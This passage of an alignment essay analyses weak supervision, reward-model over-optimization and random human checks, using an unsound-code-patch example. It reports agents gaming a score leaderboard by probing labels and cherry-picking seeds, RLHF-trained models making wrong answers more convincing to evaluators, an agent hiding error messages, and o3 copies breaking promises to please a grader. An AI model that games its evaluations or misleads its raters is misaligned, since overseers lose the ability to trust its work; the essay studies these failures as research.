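The study also shows that PGR can be misleading when the ceiling is barely above the weak teacher. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap because the gap was less than a tenth of a percentage point. That student did slightly worse than its teacher on one of the new datasets.

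### Rewarding a model's own commonest mistake

The wrong labels in these studies were whatever mistakes the weak teachers happened to make, but in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose the wrong labels deliberately. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems, rewarding each final answer that matched the stored answer. For a random share of the problems, they replaced the correct stored answer with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often.

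| Share of wrong answers | Qwen on mathematics and science | Llama on mathematics and science, Qwen on graph problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30% | Mostly close to training on correct answers | Mostly close to training on correct answers |
| 50% | Still improves | Does worse |
| 70% | Still improves | Does worse |

With 70% of the labels wrong, a Qwen model would have earned a reward on only 30% of the problems by answering them all correctly. It could have earned far more by giving its usual wrong answers, but its accuracy on separate tests still improved.

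Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the model families to pretraining. Some of the Qwen models had been pretrained on an extra trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, and even Qwen did poorly on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data. The Llama model learned wrong answers in mathematics about as fast as right ones, which suggests it was memorizing.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so exploring too few solutions did not seem to explain Llama's failure. The models differed in what the researchers call reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. An AI judge found that many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics came with reasoning that did not justify them.

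To supply what a small Llama model lacked, they then trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. With 70% of the answers wrong, this model improved more than any other version they tested. Worked reasoning without the extra mathematical text produced no meaningful improvement at that level of corruption, and the extra text with final solutions alone produced only a modest one.

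These results show that a model with enough relevant knowledge can learn to answer correctly from labels that are mostly wrong. The kind of error in the labels probably made this easier. A single method of solving equations gives the right answer to many problems, but a slip in one problem may have little in common with a slip in another. A model that improves its method is therefore rewarded on many of the correctly labeled problems, while learning one wrong answer helps it little on other problems. Approvals of unsound, intricate patches are different because a single rule, that patches with polished write-ups get approved, predicts nearly all of them.

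### Better methods found by AI agents

AI agents have since found much better ways to learn from weak labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment at Anthropic with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat answer people preferred, using only labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

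One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the weak teacher's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction agrees to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels fit best with the strong model's representations. A label fits well if the model can predict it and similar examples have the same label. This is a sensible way to remove random mistakes, but it would probably keep mistaken approvals of intricate patches, since they are predictable and similar patches have the same label.

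The agents' best method also worked when the task was to judge whether mathematical answers or computer programs were correct. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's initial judgments were less accurate. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think they may have failed to elicit the model's judgments properly, since they only had it choose between two answers without reasoning first.

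The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some exploited this by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked.

Even an agent that never cheated chose methods by their scores on correct labels. Developers can't do this for actions nobody can judge. They could find a method that works on actions people can judge and hope that it transfers, but the results on code and in production show that it may not.

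### When a student must beat its teacher

Several theorems give conditions under which a student is certain to do better than its teacher. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) assume that a student treats similar examples alike. If a mislabeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones, a student that learns the mistake will also get those other examples wrong, which raises its training loss.

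They illustrate this with movie reviews. The teacher calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can learn the same rule, including its mistakes. They also trained a student on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations. On negative reviews that the teacher labeled, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4%, across five training runs. On positive ones, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The student also did much better than chance on reviews where the teacher had abstained, with error rates of at most 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

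The theorem measures resemblance with a number *c*, called expansion. Any large enough group of correctly labeled examples that the student gets right must have neighbors (similar examples) that include a minimum share of the mislabeled ones. If the group is a share *p* of all the correctly labeled examples, that minimum is *c* × *p*. The researchers estimated *c* at about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which is consistent with the student correcting mistakes only on negative reviews.

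For a student that always gives neighbors the same label, the theorem says

true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5*c*)

where α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. The theorem also requires that the student not disagree with the teacher too often.

Raters wrongly approve 9,000 of the 50,000 unsound patches, so α is 0.18. The naive predictor approves all 10,000 intricate ones, so its true error is 20%. It disagrees with the raters on the 1,000 they rejected, or 2% of the total. If *c* were 0.8, the bound would be 0.02 + 0.18 × (1 − 1.2), which is about −0.02. An error rate can't be negative, so the naive predictor could not exist under these conditions.

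It can exist if the model represents simple and intricate patches very differently. The simple unsound patches, which raters reject, are then not neighbors of the intricate ones, so *c* is 0. The bound becomes 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, which equals the naive predictor's error. The student can then learn the raters' mistakes on intricate patches without making any mistakes on simple ones.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider a student that predicts a number and trains to minimize squared error. They assume that the functions the student can learn include the true one and form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Then

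student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.09 and the student can't get closer than 0.04 to the teacher's labels, the student's true error is at most 0.05. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends this to classification, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of misfit.

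In both theorems, the guaranteed improvement comes entirely from the student's inability to copy its teacher, so it disappears when the teacher's systematic mistakes are easy to learn. For example, a predictor that can output 0.9 for every intricate patch matches the raters' average rating exactly, so its misfit and guaranteed improvement are both zero. A student might still do better than its teacher in practice, for instance if training stops early, but these theorems would not explain why.

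Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the training process using reward models built from small two-layer neural networks. In their setup, the true reward depends on several features. For each feature, pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search to a small set of directions in its representation space, but has not identified which one is right. They prove that training on a weak teacher's scores can lead the strong model to the right direction for a feature with relatively few examples, and that the model retains what it had learned about other features.

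The proof assumes that every neuron in the weak model already points almost exactly in the right direction, and the weak model's own errors limit the accuracy it guarantees. In the patch example, the raters' scores would already have to track soundness closely. The theorem guarantees nothing if the scores mostly track the polish of the write-up, even if the pretrained model can find faults.

### How well a small model stands in for a person

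These experiments probably give too optimistic a picture of training on human labels, because human raters differ from small models. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining teaches language models to predict what people say, but gives them no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small models. A student model may therefore copy human mistakes much more easily, and the experiment that stated the supervisor's answer in each question shows how bad the results could be.

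The pretraining text also contains many of the right answers. A student model asked about basic chemistry was probably trained on the correct explanation many times, so a few wrong labels may not matter much. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student models had learned to represent images without any labels and still recovered about half of the gap. But a capable AI might find a flaw in a patch by a method nobody has written about, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

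On some topics, the pretraining text contains the same misconceptions that raters have, so pretraining and ratings would both push the predictor toward the same mistake. Pretraining doesn't usually reinforce a small model's errors in this way.

The experiments on reward models are also limited because their correct labels are mostly preferences that people expressed, so the ceiling is a model that predicts those preferences as well as it can. A student that reached a PGR of 1 on OpenAI's data would have learned to predict the human raters' choices, including their errors, without copying the small model's mistakes. In the terms of the patch example, these experiments measure progress from a poor imitation of naive approval to a good one. The science questions and mathematics problems come closer to testing for informed approval, because their answers don't depend on what a rater thought.

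Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third graders supervise the strongest available models. The supervisors would then make human mistakes, and adults would still know the right answers. A version for code could use novice programmers as raters and experienced reviewers to find the faults the novices missed. It could cover only patches that someone can judge.

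## What happens when an agent searches for actions the predictor scores highly

The experiments so far mostly measured a predictor's errors on actions that someone else had chosen. When an agent drafts 100 patches and submits the one with the highest score, it tends to submit a patch that the predictor overrates, because overrating a patch raises its score. Even if the predictor's errors cancel out on average across patches, they can therefore determine which patch the agent submits.

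### How selection favors overrated actions

Researchers call this selection method best-of-*n* sampling. Suppose each action's score is its true value (informed approval, measured relative to the average action) plus a bias that the predictor learned from its raters. Suppose also that value and bias are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1).

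The largest of 100 draws from that distribution averages about 2.51. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the best of 100 scores averages about 3.55. Value and bias vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the highest score. On average, the chosen action is worth about 1.77 and the predictor overrates it by the same amount, although it doesn't overrate the average action.

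Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If value and bias are independent and normal with averages of zero, then

average value of an action with score *s* = *s* × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(bias))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

If raters can't judge the actions at all, their ratings contain no information about value, and the score is only bias. The highest score among 100 actions is still about 2.51, but the action with that score is worth 0 on average, the same as an action picked at random.

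| Actions searched | Best score when value and bias both count | Value of that action | Best score when only bias counts | Value of that action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the scores would conclude in both cases that searching harder was working.

Most searches probably cover both judgeable and unjudgeable actions. Suppose 80 of the 100 actions are judgeable and get scores equal to their values, while the other 20 get scores that are pure bias. If the bias has a standard deviation of 1, an unjudgeable action gets the highest score 20% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, this happens about 88% of the time, and the chosen action is worth only about 0.33 on average. An agent that ignored the 20 unjudgeable actions would choose an action worth 2.43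 on average.

So a small share of unjudgeable actions can make up most of the top-scoring actions a search finds, if their scores vary enough. In the patch example, the naive predictor gives every intricate patch the same score, 0.9, and gives sound, simple patches 0.95, so an agent that is free to choose will submit simple patches. Problems arise when a job requires an intricate patch, or when a persuasive write-up pushes an intricate patch's score above 0.95.

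### Why rare, extreme errors are worse

Assuming normally distributed errors is fairly optimistic, because the normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a familiar example.

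Suppose an action's score is its true value plus an error, and the action scores 10. If value and error are both standard normal, a value of 5 and an error of 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a value of 0 and an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of a high value. If the error instead follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and the value is still normal, then a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times more likely than a value of 5 and an error of 5.

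Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than value's, the average value of actions scoring above a threshold falls back to that of a random action as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit.

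Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing an agent for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty can fail when the scores have heavy tails. Suppose one action in a million scores 1,000. An agent that takes it 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 and moves only about 0.08 nats. If another action scores 10,000 and is a thousand times rarer, an agent that takes it 0.1% of the time also gains about 10 points but moves only about 0.013 nats. With heavy enough tails, an agent can get an arbitrarily high average score at almost no penalty, while its actions are worth no more than before.

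Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normal. They also searched directly for word sequences with extreme scores. An agent that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points, very little for a divergence of more than 13 nats from its original behavior. They could not search every possible text, and the two models were small.

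Developers can also rule out heavy-tailed errors by limiting the score. For example, a predictor that outputs a probability of approval can never be wrong by more than 1. But this doesn't help with the unjudgeable actions in the table above, where the errors are already light-tailed and the highest-scoring of 10,000 actions is still worth 0.

### Over-optimization curves and what they measure

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how a reward model's scores become less reliable as an agent searches for answers that the model scores highly. Large numbers of human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these, had agents search for answers that the proxies scored highly,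 and then scored those answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the agent's starting behavior, the curves fit two formulas:

gold score with best-of-*n* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

gold score with reinforcement learning = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here α is roughly how fast the agent improves at first, and β is how fast errors offset that improvement. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score would fall back to its starting level at the best of roughly 200 billion. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

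The best-of-*n* formula, guessed from searches of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would continue to reward length after extra length had stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall.

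Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. Since the reward models they tested had light tails, they suspect that the errors depend on value. An example of theirs shows how much this matters. Suppose value is standard normal, and the predictor scores every action with a value above 1 or below −1 exactly. For the ordinary actions in between, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. At every level of value, the errors average zero. Yet the actions that score above 1 have an average value of about 0.74, and those that score above 3 have an average of only about 0.34. With a high enough threshold, nearly everything the agent finds is an overrated ordinary action, so the average value can never climb above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection eventually pushes the average up toward 1.)

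*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimize too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their curves well, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons *M* and the KL divergence *K* that the agent may use:

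gain ∝ √min(ln *M*, *K*), approximately

In their model, an agent gains nothing by searching harder than the data can support, and extra data doesn't help an agent that barely searches. They tested the prediction about data with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score grew in line with √ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln *M* by only 40%. The trend also held when they randomly flipped a third of the labels.

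In the experiments of Gao and of Aouad, a gold model stands in for the human rater. Its scores are used both as training labels and as the truth, so its ratings are correct by definition. The curves therefore measure prediction error but not rater error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention people who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If a predictor matched its raters perfectly, its curve would not peak and then decline, but an agent using it could still fill a codebase with polished patches that leak data if the raters approved them.

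### What happened when people judged the results

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured rater error directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known right answers, trained models to score well on a stand-in for human judgment, and asked people to evaluate outputs from before and after that training.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

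For the passages, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model based on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and another against a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This was a reasonable substitute, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and individual evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

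| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong outputs themselves had become more convincing.

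The evaluators kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Still, between 71% and 90% of them got worse at evaluating, depending on the setup.

On the passages, the trained models made up better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, which the incorrect programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

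Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the ordinary training. On passages, the model's explanations stayed unconvincing because the training didn't reward it for improving them. This is good evidence that what the ordinary training rewarded, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the earlier models misleading.

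The result also shows that the models were exploiting more than quirks of the reward. If a model had found a nonsense string that the reward model happened to score highly, its score would have risen but human approval would not have. Approval rose because the reward and the people shared some weaknesses.

The effect might be smaller elsewhere. The models had only 7 billion parameters and were weak at these tasks. The paper's list of training inputs for the first task includes the question and the two options but not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, learning to persuade would have been much easier than learning to be right. The time limits also matter, because the correct answers for the passages came from people who read without a time limit. Naive approval given within three minutes might be a poor guide to what the same people would say after an hour. But a more capable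 model might produce errors that they would still miss after an hour.

### Errors that do no harm, or even help

A wrong score matters less if the agent never comes across the action. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which mistakes in a reward affect an agent trained by policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes an action's preference level (the number that determines how likely the agent is to choose it) at a rate of

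(probability of the action) × (its score − the average score)

Training does little to reinforce an overrated action that the agent almost never tries. The predictor's mistakes about actions that score below average are usually harmless too, because training pushes the agent away from those actions anyway.

Some of the predictor's mistakes speed up learning. Suppose an agent submits an adequate patch half the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and a useless one otherwise. If these score 0.5, 1 and 0, the average is 0.26. The agent's preference for the adequate patch grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12, while its preference for the excellent one grows at 0.01 × (1 − 0.26), or about 0.007. The agent may get stuck on adequate patches for a long time. If the predictor wrongly gives the adequate patch 0, the average falls to 0.01, the agent starts to move away from adequate patches,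 and its preference for excellent ones grows at about 0.01.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to build measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

This is somewhat reassuring about strange actions that a predictor overrates by accident, at least early in training. The theory covers simplified agents, though, and its guarantee for rare actions weakens as training goes on. It is less reassuring about polished write-ups, because language models produce them all the time. It also doesn't apply to Christiano's imaginary agent Arthur, who takes the action with the highest estimate, however unlikely he would otherwise have been to try it.

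### Whether approval-directed agents fail gracefully

To support his claim that approval-directed agents fail gracefully, Christiano imagined that Hugh, the human rater, was apathetic and rated actions superficially. He expected Arthur, the approval-directed agent, merely to do a half-hearted job, and thought that people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, may have reason to hide the mistake.

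The best-of-100 example partly supports him. When scores are pure bias, the chosen action is on average no better or worse than a random one, so the search gains nothing. But this assumes that bias and value are independent. Suppose patches that skip security checks run faster and look better in speed tests, so that bias and value have a correlation of −0.3. The highest-scoring of 100 patches is then worth about −0.3 × 2.51 = −0.75, and searching through more patches lowers the value further. Even a random choice may be unacceptable when half of the intricate patches are unsound and some expose customer records.

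The experiments by Wen and colleagues are evidence that people would not soon notice. The reward for programs was about as superficial as one that an apathetic Hugh would give. The trained model got better at writing programs that passed simple tests rather than becoming half-hearted, and its mistakes became harder to find. Nobody had deliberately approved of hiding anything. Similarly, the agent in the CUDA example hid error messages simply because the rater preferred the resulting log.

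These experiments didn't test another part of Christiano's claim, because the models gave only one answer to each question. Christiano argues that a goal-directed agent might manipulate Hugh today to get better ratings tomorrow, but Arthur gains nothing by doing so, because he compares actions only by the rating he expects for each one.

Christiano worried that Arthur might find actions Hugh overrates, but he answered that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too. To find a good patch, Arthur has to decide what to consider, which calculations to run and when to stop. If he makes these decisions based on what Hugh would approve of, he won't look for Hugh's blind spots, because Hugh would disapprove of looking for them.

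This would rule out an explicit plan to fool the reviewer, but it might not stop ordinary selection. Hugh might well approve of "Draft 100 versions and keep the one with the highest predicted approval", because it sounds sensible. But if the patches are unjudgeable, that step selects for bias as strongly as a deliberate search for persuasive write-ups among the same 100 drafts. To spot this, Hugh would have to understand the statistics of selection as well as software. He would also have to judge the internal steps reliably, and those of an advanced AI may be as hard to follow as its actions.

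Christiano also accepted that his approach would not work for an AI found by a search that looks only at behavior and gives developers little insight into its internal structure. Reinforcement learning on a predictor's scores comes close to this, since it strengthens whatever internal steps led to a high score, whether or not Hugh would have liked them. Wen and colleagues trained their models this way, so their results do not test Christiano's reply, but they do show what can happen without something like it.

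### Agents that learn to aim at the grader

An agent trained on scores may learn by trial and error to take actions the predictor overrates, without representing the predictor at all. It could also learn to work out what the scoring process will reward, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and calls the scoring process the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helpful behavior, an agent that wants high scores behaves just like one that wants to help its users.

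The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

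The measure compares how often the two copies write code in a particular style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the users prefer it)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Before relying on the method, the researchers tested it on models that they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it picked out the right one.

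They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against a fictional European law, the gap changed comparatively little during training.

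A further test involved honesty. The model had made an explicit promise and could complete its task only by breaking it.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

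These experiments studied trained agents, not approval predictors. Reward-seeking by an agent changes which patches a fixed predictor has to score, but not the score it gives to an intricate patch. The patches change because an agent that understands its grader can directly produce the write-ups that reviewers overrate. The o3 copies had no safety training, and the graders were mostly automated checks on code. An agent trained mainly on human approval might learn to model the reviewers instead.

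*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that varied training favors reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick for one kind of programming test helps only on that kind of test. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. If real training works the same way, adding more kinds of tasks could teach an agent to look for its grader's mistakes, even though developers often add variety hoping the agent will learn what they actually want.

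In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can use it to test arguments like the one from the toy model.

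## What random checks by the same raters can and cannot correct

When an agent acts on predicted approval, its predictor will sometimes score actions wrongly. Christiano's remedy is counterfactual oversight, in which people rate a small random sample of the agent's actions and the predictor keeps learning from those ratings.

1. The predictor estimates the rating a person would give an action if someone asked, and the agent uses this estimate to decide what to do.
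2. A random draw that the agent can't foresee decides whether a person will rate the action. The chance can be as low as 0.001%, or about ten ratings a day for a system that makes a million decisions a day.
3. If the draw selects the action, a person sees the relevant context and rates it, possibly long after the agent has acted.
4. Developers add the rating to the training data and update the predictor.

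A check may therefore come too late to stop a bad action, but it can improve later predictions.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme as supervised learning that continues indefinitely on randomly chosen training cases. It adds that the prediction must not influence the rating. A reviewer who saw "predicted approval: 0.92" might agree because of the number, and the prediction would then have caused the rating that confirmed it.

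### Why the checked actions represent the rest

Let *L* be the predictor's loss on an action, measured against the rating a person would give. Let *C* be 1 if a check falls on the action and 0 if not, with a probability ε of a check. The draw doesn't depend on the action or the prediction, so

E[*C* × *L*] = ε × E[*L*]

Dividing both sides by ε shows that the expected loss on checked actions equals the expected loss on all actions. A predictor can do well on the checked actions and badly on the others only by luck, which becomes less likely with more checks. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the predictor stays fixed, the average loss over 1,000 checks is within about 0.043 of the expected loss at least 95% of the time.

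This holds no matter how strange the actions are or how the predictor generalizes, as long as the agent can't tell when a check is coming. Otherwise, it could submit simple patches whenever a check was due.

Asking a person only when the predictor is unsure would miss the cases where it is confidently wrong. In his Arbital essay about Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, the agent he oversees, Christiano advises that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows.

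Random checks also keep measuring the reward model's error as the agent's behavior changes, because they sample its current actions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model with a low error on its own data can still produce an agent that falls far short of the best possible one. The main cause is that training moves the agent toward actions unlike those in the data.

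The predictor may still do badly for a while after such a change. The essay *low stakes alignment* argues that this is tolerable when each decision matters little, because the mistakes made while adapting do little total harm. It compares the argument to a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner does over a long run than the best fixed predictor in some class. If the total shortfall is at most √*T* after *T* decisions, it averages at most 0.001 per decision over a million decisions. But the bound still allows 1,000 complete failures in a row. A software company could tolerate those failures if they were bad patches it could undo, but not if they irreversibly exposed customer records.

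### What more checks teach the predictor

The guarantee covers prediction error, because *L* compares the output with the rating the person would give. As in the original training, the loss is lowest when the output equals the share of raters who would approve. So where naive and informed approval differ, more checks move the predictor toward naive approval.

In the patch example, checking 1% of 100,000 patches yields about 800 ratings of simple patches and 200 of intricate ones. The naive and informed predictors agree on the simple patches, so the 800 ratings favor neither. Each intricate rating counts against the informed predictor by about 1.2 nats, so the 200 together shift the odds toward the naive predictor by about 240 nats, a factor of about 10^104. Even if the informed predictor started with an advantage of 1,000 bits, about 2,900 checks would erase it.

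The result depends on what raters do with patches they can't judge. The last column compares the informed predictor with whichever predictor fits the ratings best.

| What raters do with intricate patches | Output that fits best | Evidence against the informed predictor from 200 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | Any | None |
| Guess | 0.5 | 166 nats |
| Trust the write-up | 0.9 | 240 nats |
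| Reject them all | 0 | 305 nats |

Checks can therefore make a good predictor worse. Suppose developers train only on simple patches and happen to get the informed predictor. If they then add random checks by the same raters, they add the mistaken approvals that they had kept out of the training data.

The same thing happens when checks correct the agent's reward directly. In Arbital's *ai control on cheap*, Christiano suggests giving the agent the predicted approval A′ for every action. On a random fraction ε of actions, a person also supplies a rating A, and the agent receives an extra reward of (A − A′)/ε. The average reward is then

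A′ + ε × (A − A′)/ε = A

On average, the agent learns as if a person had rated everything, however bad the predictor is. (A bad predictor does make the corrections large and erratic, so learning takes longer.)

Now suppose the predictor is informed and gives an unsound intricate patch 0.05. With checks on 1% of patches, an approval adds 95 to the agent's reward and a rejection subtracts 5. Raters approve 90% of these patches, so the average correction is 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 5 = 85 per check, or 0.85 per patch across all such patches. The checks therefore raise the average reward for an unsound intricate patch from 0.05 to 0.9.

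Christiano states the condition under which this kind of training is safe: A and the action's true value, V, must have the same expected value given any evidence the agent has. The rating must therefore reflect everything the agent can tell about the action. An agent that knows a patch is unsound violates this condition, because it expects a V of 0 but an A of 0.9. Christiano hopes to meet the condition by giving raters hours of time and capable AI assistants, which means changing who does the checking.

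### Errors that checks do correct

Random checks work well when raters can judge an action better than the predictor can. Suppose a predictor has learned that patches with many automated tests are sound, and the agent starts padding unsound simple patches with trivial tests. The predictor gives these patches a 0.95 chance of approval, but raters notice the padding and reject them. Each rejection lowers the predictor's log score by about 2.9 nats relative to a rival that gives the patches a 0.05 chance, so ten rejections shift the odds toward the rival by a factor of about six trillion. If padded patches make up 1% of the agent's output, 1,000 checks will include about ten of them.

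Checks also show when standards have changed. If a company adopts stricter coding rules, raters will start rejecting patches they used to approve, and a predictor that gives more weight to recent ratings will learn the new standard.

Correcting underrated actions is harder, because an agent rarely takes actions that its predictor scores low. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that features a reward model overrates become more common in new feedback, while features it underrates disappear. Once they disappear, feedback can't easily correct the mistake. Developers could reduce this problem by also checking some of the drafts the agent discarded.

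Checking only a random sample of patches gives reviewers more time for each one. Spending a 40-hour week on each of 1,000 patches would take 40,000 hours, the same as spending 24 minutes on each of the 100,000. The predictor could then learn the ratings reviewers give after a week of study. For the database patch, which a reviewer rates 0.9 after five minutes and 0.5 after a week, its output would fall to 0.5.

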